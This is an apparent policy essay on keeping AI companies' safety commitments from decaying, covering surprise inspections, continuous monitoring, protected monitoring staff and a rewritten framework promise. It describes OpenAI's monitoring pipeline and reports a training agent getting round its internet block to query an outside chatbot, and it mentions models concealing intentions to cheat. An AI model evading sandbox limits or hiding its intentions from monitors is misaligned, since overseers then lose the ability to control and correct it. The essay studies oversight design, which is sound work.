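A company can make copying harder by reporting figures that only current work can produce, such as how many alerts staff reviewed each week, how long the oldest alert waited, and how many planted test alerts staff caught. It could also predict in each report how its models will score on dangerous tasks six months later, then assess that prediction in the next report. A team that had stopped following the models would struggle to predict these scores well.

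Weekly records are also harder to improve at the last minute than a description of how things stand on one day. A company can tidy up in the fortnight before the report, but it can't change how long alerts waited in July without falsifying its records.

### Checks at unannounced times

Surprise inspections are meant to stop companies from concentrating safety effort around a known date. Their success depends on how often inspectors come and what happens to a company that fails.

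Suppose a company saves 1 unit for every week it leaves a safeguard switched off. If inspectors always come in the last week of the year, it can save 51 units without risk. If they come in one randomly chosen week, the company has a 1 in 52 chance of being caught each week, so it gains by cheating unless the penalty exceeds 52 units. With four inspections in separate random weeks, the penalty only has to exceed 13 units.

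How the week is chosen also matters. If a company knows it will be inspected exactly once a year and the inspectors come in February, it can relax until the following January. Deciding by a separate random draw each week whether to inspect prevents this, because an inspection one week doesn't make an inspection the next week less likely.

A Danish trial found no benefit from surprise inspections of hospitals. Outside surveyors check whether Denmark's public hospitals meet quality standards for accreditation, and critics had complained that hospitals could prepare for announced visits. For *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) invited every public hospital to take part, and randomly assigned 12 of the 23 that agreed to unannounced surveys and the other 11 to announced ones. According to a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and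 Quality, the trial found no difference in how well the two groups met the standards.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of hospitals that chose different kinds of survey, because random assignment makes other explanations less likely. But with only 23 hospitals, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. All the hospitals had also agreed to the possibility of a surprise visit, so those in the unannounced group may have stayed ready. In that case, the prospect of a surprise visit would have kept them compliant without producing a measurable difference between the groups. The trial measured compliance with standards, so it can't show whether patients were safer.

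The result is compatible with the finding that American air was dirtier on days when monitors were off, because a factory can delay dirty work by a day, while a hospital can't train its nurses or rewrite its procedures overnight. Surprise should therefore matter most for things that a company can change quickly, which at an AI company include how many people review alerts, which staff have access to a model, and whether its filters are running. Surprise should matter less for the design of a data centre.

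A company can also make an inspection ineffective by limiting what inspectors may see. OpenAI has started a programme that could help prevent this. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. They will work in a secure space on the company's premises, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

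Assessors who are already on site can look at this week's alerts without an appointment. But the rules also include a process for agreeing the scope of each assessment, so the scope is not a surprise. The arrangement would work as a random check only if assessors could choose some questions and times themselves.

### Continuous monitoring with protected staff

US government policy once required agencies to renew the security authorisation of each computer system at least every three years. A system could change a lot between reviews, and agencies had an incentive to concentrate on the paperwork for the next review. In the 2010s, the policy moved towards continuous monitoring, in which agencies keep checking their controls and update the authorisation as they learn more. The change shows that officials had lost confidence in the three-year cycle, but it alone is not evidence that agencies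 suffered fewer breaches afterwards.

OpenAI's monitoring gives a better idea of what this requires of an AI company. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. For the most serious alerts, the system calls the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it watches.

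Before the July hack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought riskiest and did not cover every training run with tools. It now monitors almost all use of its frontier models. An incident on 20 September suggests that the wider coverage is useful. While training on a task that involved searching, an agent got round the block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

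However, staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert was one of the most serious kind, that was about two hours longer than OpenAI's rule allowed. The company then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and strengthened the barriers. It also has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The September delay was short compared with waiting for a quarterly report, which might have revealed the problem months later, but it shows that detection is only useful if somebody is ready to act.

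The reason to protect a minimum number of monitoring staff is that monitoring has no finishing date, so managers can borrow its people whenever another task is late. In the earlier example, a rule protecting the monitoring team's weekly maintenance hours would have prevented the decline, but the team would have missed management's target for alerts. Managers would notice the missed target but not the decline they had avoided, so they are unlikely to keep to such a rule unless someone requires them to.

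A company can meet the staffing minimum on paper by counting managers or by replacing experienced reviewers with new ones. The minimum may also become too high as software improves. Measuring results as well as staff reduces both problems. For instance, an assessor could plant 20 realistic alerts a month and publish how many the team caught.

Models can also become harder to monitor. OpenAI tests for this, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. If models stopped writing down such intentions, a team could meet its staffing minimum every week and still miss more cheating than before.

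### One promise, rewritten

Suppose that on 1 March an AI company promises to "publish a safety framework by 1 June". It has ten safety specialists, of whom six monitor its models and four do other safety work. Writing the framework will take 50 person-weeks, the equivalent of five weeks of work by all ten specialists.

Under the current promise, managers can do nothing on the framework until 27 April and then put all ten people on it for five weeks. The company meets its deadline, but nobody monitors the models in May. On 2 June, the company can move everyone to other work and never look at the framework again.

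A better promise would read:

- By 1 June, we will publish a framework that sets out our danger thresholds, the tests for each, the safeguards each requires, and who decides.
- We will reassess the risks before staff use a new model outside the research environment, before we release it, and whenever a test score comes within an agreed margin of a threshold.
- Until 1 June, at least five specialists will work full time on monitoring.
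- An outside assessor will draw lots every Monday, with a 1 in 26 chance of an inspection that week.
- On 1 December, we will publish what we found, each reassessment and its result, and our monitoring staff and alert delays for every week since 1 March.

The minimum has the largest effect on the schedule. It leaves five people to write the framework, which takes them ten weeks, so work has to start by 23 March. This makes a last-minute rush much harder. One person leaves monitoring for those ten weeks, compared with six for five weeks under the original promise, so the loss of monitoring falls from 30 person-weeks to 10.

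The estimates below are for the first year, assuming that each of three reassessments takes six person-weeks and each inspection takes four person-weeks of the company's own time.

| Part | Cost in person-weeks | An easy way to evade it | Wording that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 50 | Publish something vague, or call it a draft | List the required contents in March |
| Trigger | 18 | Describe a new model as an update, or loosen the threshold | Apply any looser threshold only to models not yet in training |
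| Monitoring minimum | None directly, but managers lose flexibility | Count managers or beginners as monitors | Name the roles that count, and test the team with planted alerts |
| Random check | 8, plus the assessor's fee | Delay access until staff have tidied up | Require access within an hour, and publish any refusal |
| December report | 5 | Leave out bad weeks | Fix the list of figures in March |

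The package takes 81 person-weeks, compared with 50 for the original promise. That is about 16% of what ten people can do in a year, up from about 10%. The extra 31 person-weeks could displace other safety work unless the company hires more people or moves people from product teams. Monitoring would also add computing costs if the company doesn't already pay them.

A random check with a 1 in 26 chance each week gives two inspections a year on average, but only about a 40% chance of any inspection in the 13 weeks before 1 June, when managers are most tempted to move the monitors. Raising the weekly chance to 1 in 8 until that date would increase this to about 82%. The company would then expect one or two inspections before June, which together would take about six person-weeks. Inspections also need a consequence, so the assessor should at least be free to publish the result without the company's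 approval.

The minimum ends on 1 June, so the company could cut its monitoring the next day. The December report would show the cut, but only six months later. Extending the minimum to 1 December would address decay more directly, but it would also restrict managers for longer.

The company should also be able to go below the minimum openly. If work on the framework uncovers a serious security flaw in May, moving two monitors to repair it may be the right decision. The company could allow this if a named executive approves it in writing and it is announced within a week. An executive who has to explain the decision in public is less likely to use the exception just to finish a document.

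A company with only two safety specialists couldn't do all of this, because 81 person-weeks would take up more than three-quarters of their year. It could write a shorter framework and share an assessor with other small companies. The date and the review before release are probably the parts to keep, since they take little work to administer and make sure someone considers the risks before the public is exposed to them.

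### Why the date should stay

Another option is to drop the date from this package and let the company publish the framework when it is ready. The work might be better, but the field changes so fast that it might also arrive too late to matter. Less than nine weeks passed between OpenAI's discovery of the July hack and its announcement that Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity level. A company that had promised in June to strengthen its safeguards "in due course" could have kept that promise and still acted too late.

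A company that releases a model every four months and delays its framework by a year will release three models before the framework can help. The finished framework may still prevent more harm in the long run if it is much better than an early draft would have been, but those three releases are a reason to publish a modest version early and improve it. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that, for risk management in general, early release and repeated revision may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. This approach depends on the revisions happening, so the package adds triggers and a later report.

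Dates are also much easier for outsiders to check than the alternatives. Anyone can go online on 2 June and see whether the framework exists. Outsiders would need test results that the company controls to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they would need access to the company to check its monitoring. Even a company's critics and managers can usually agree on whether it met a date.

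Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves until the end of June 2027 to finish the encryption switch, so on 1 July customers and journalists can ask both companies whether they have finished. If the companies had promised to switch "as soon as possible", nobody could prove that they had broken the promise.
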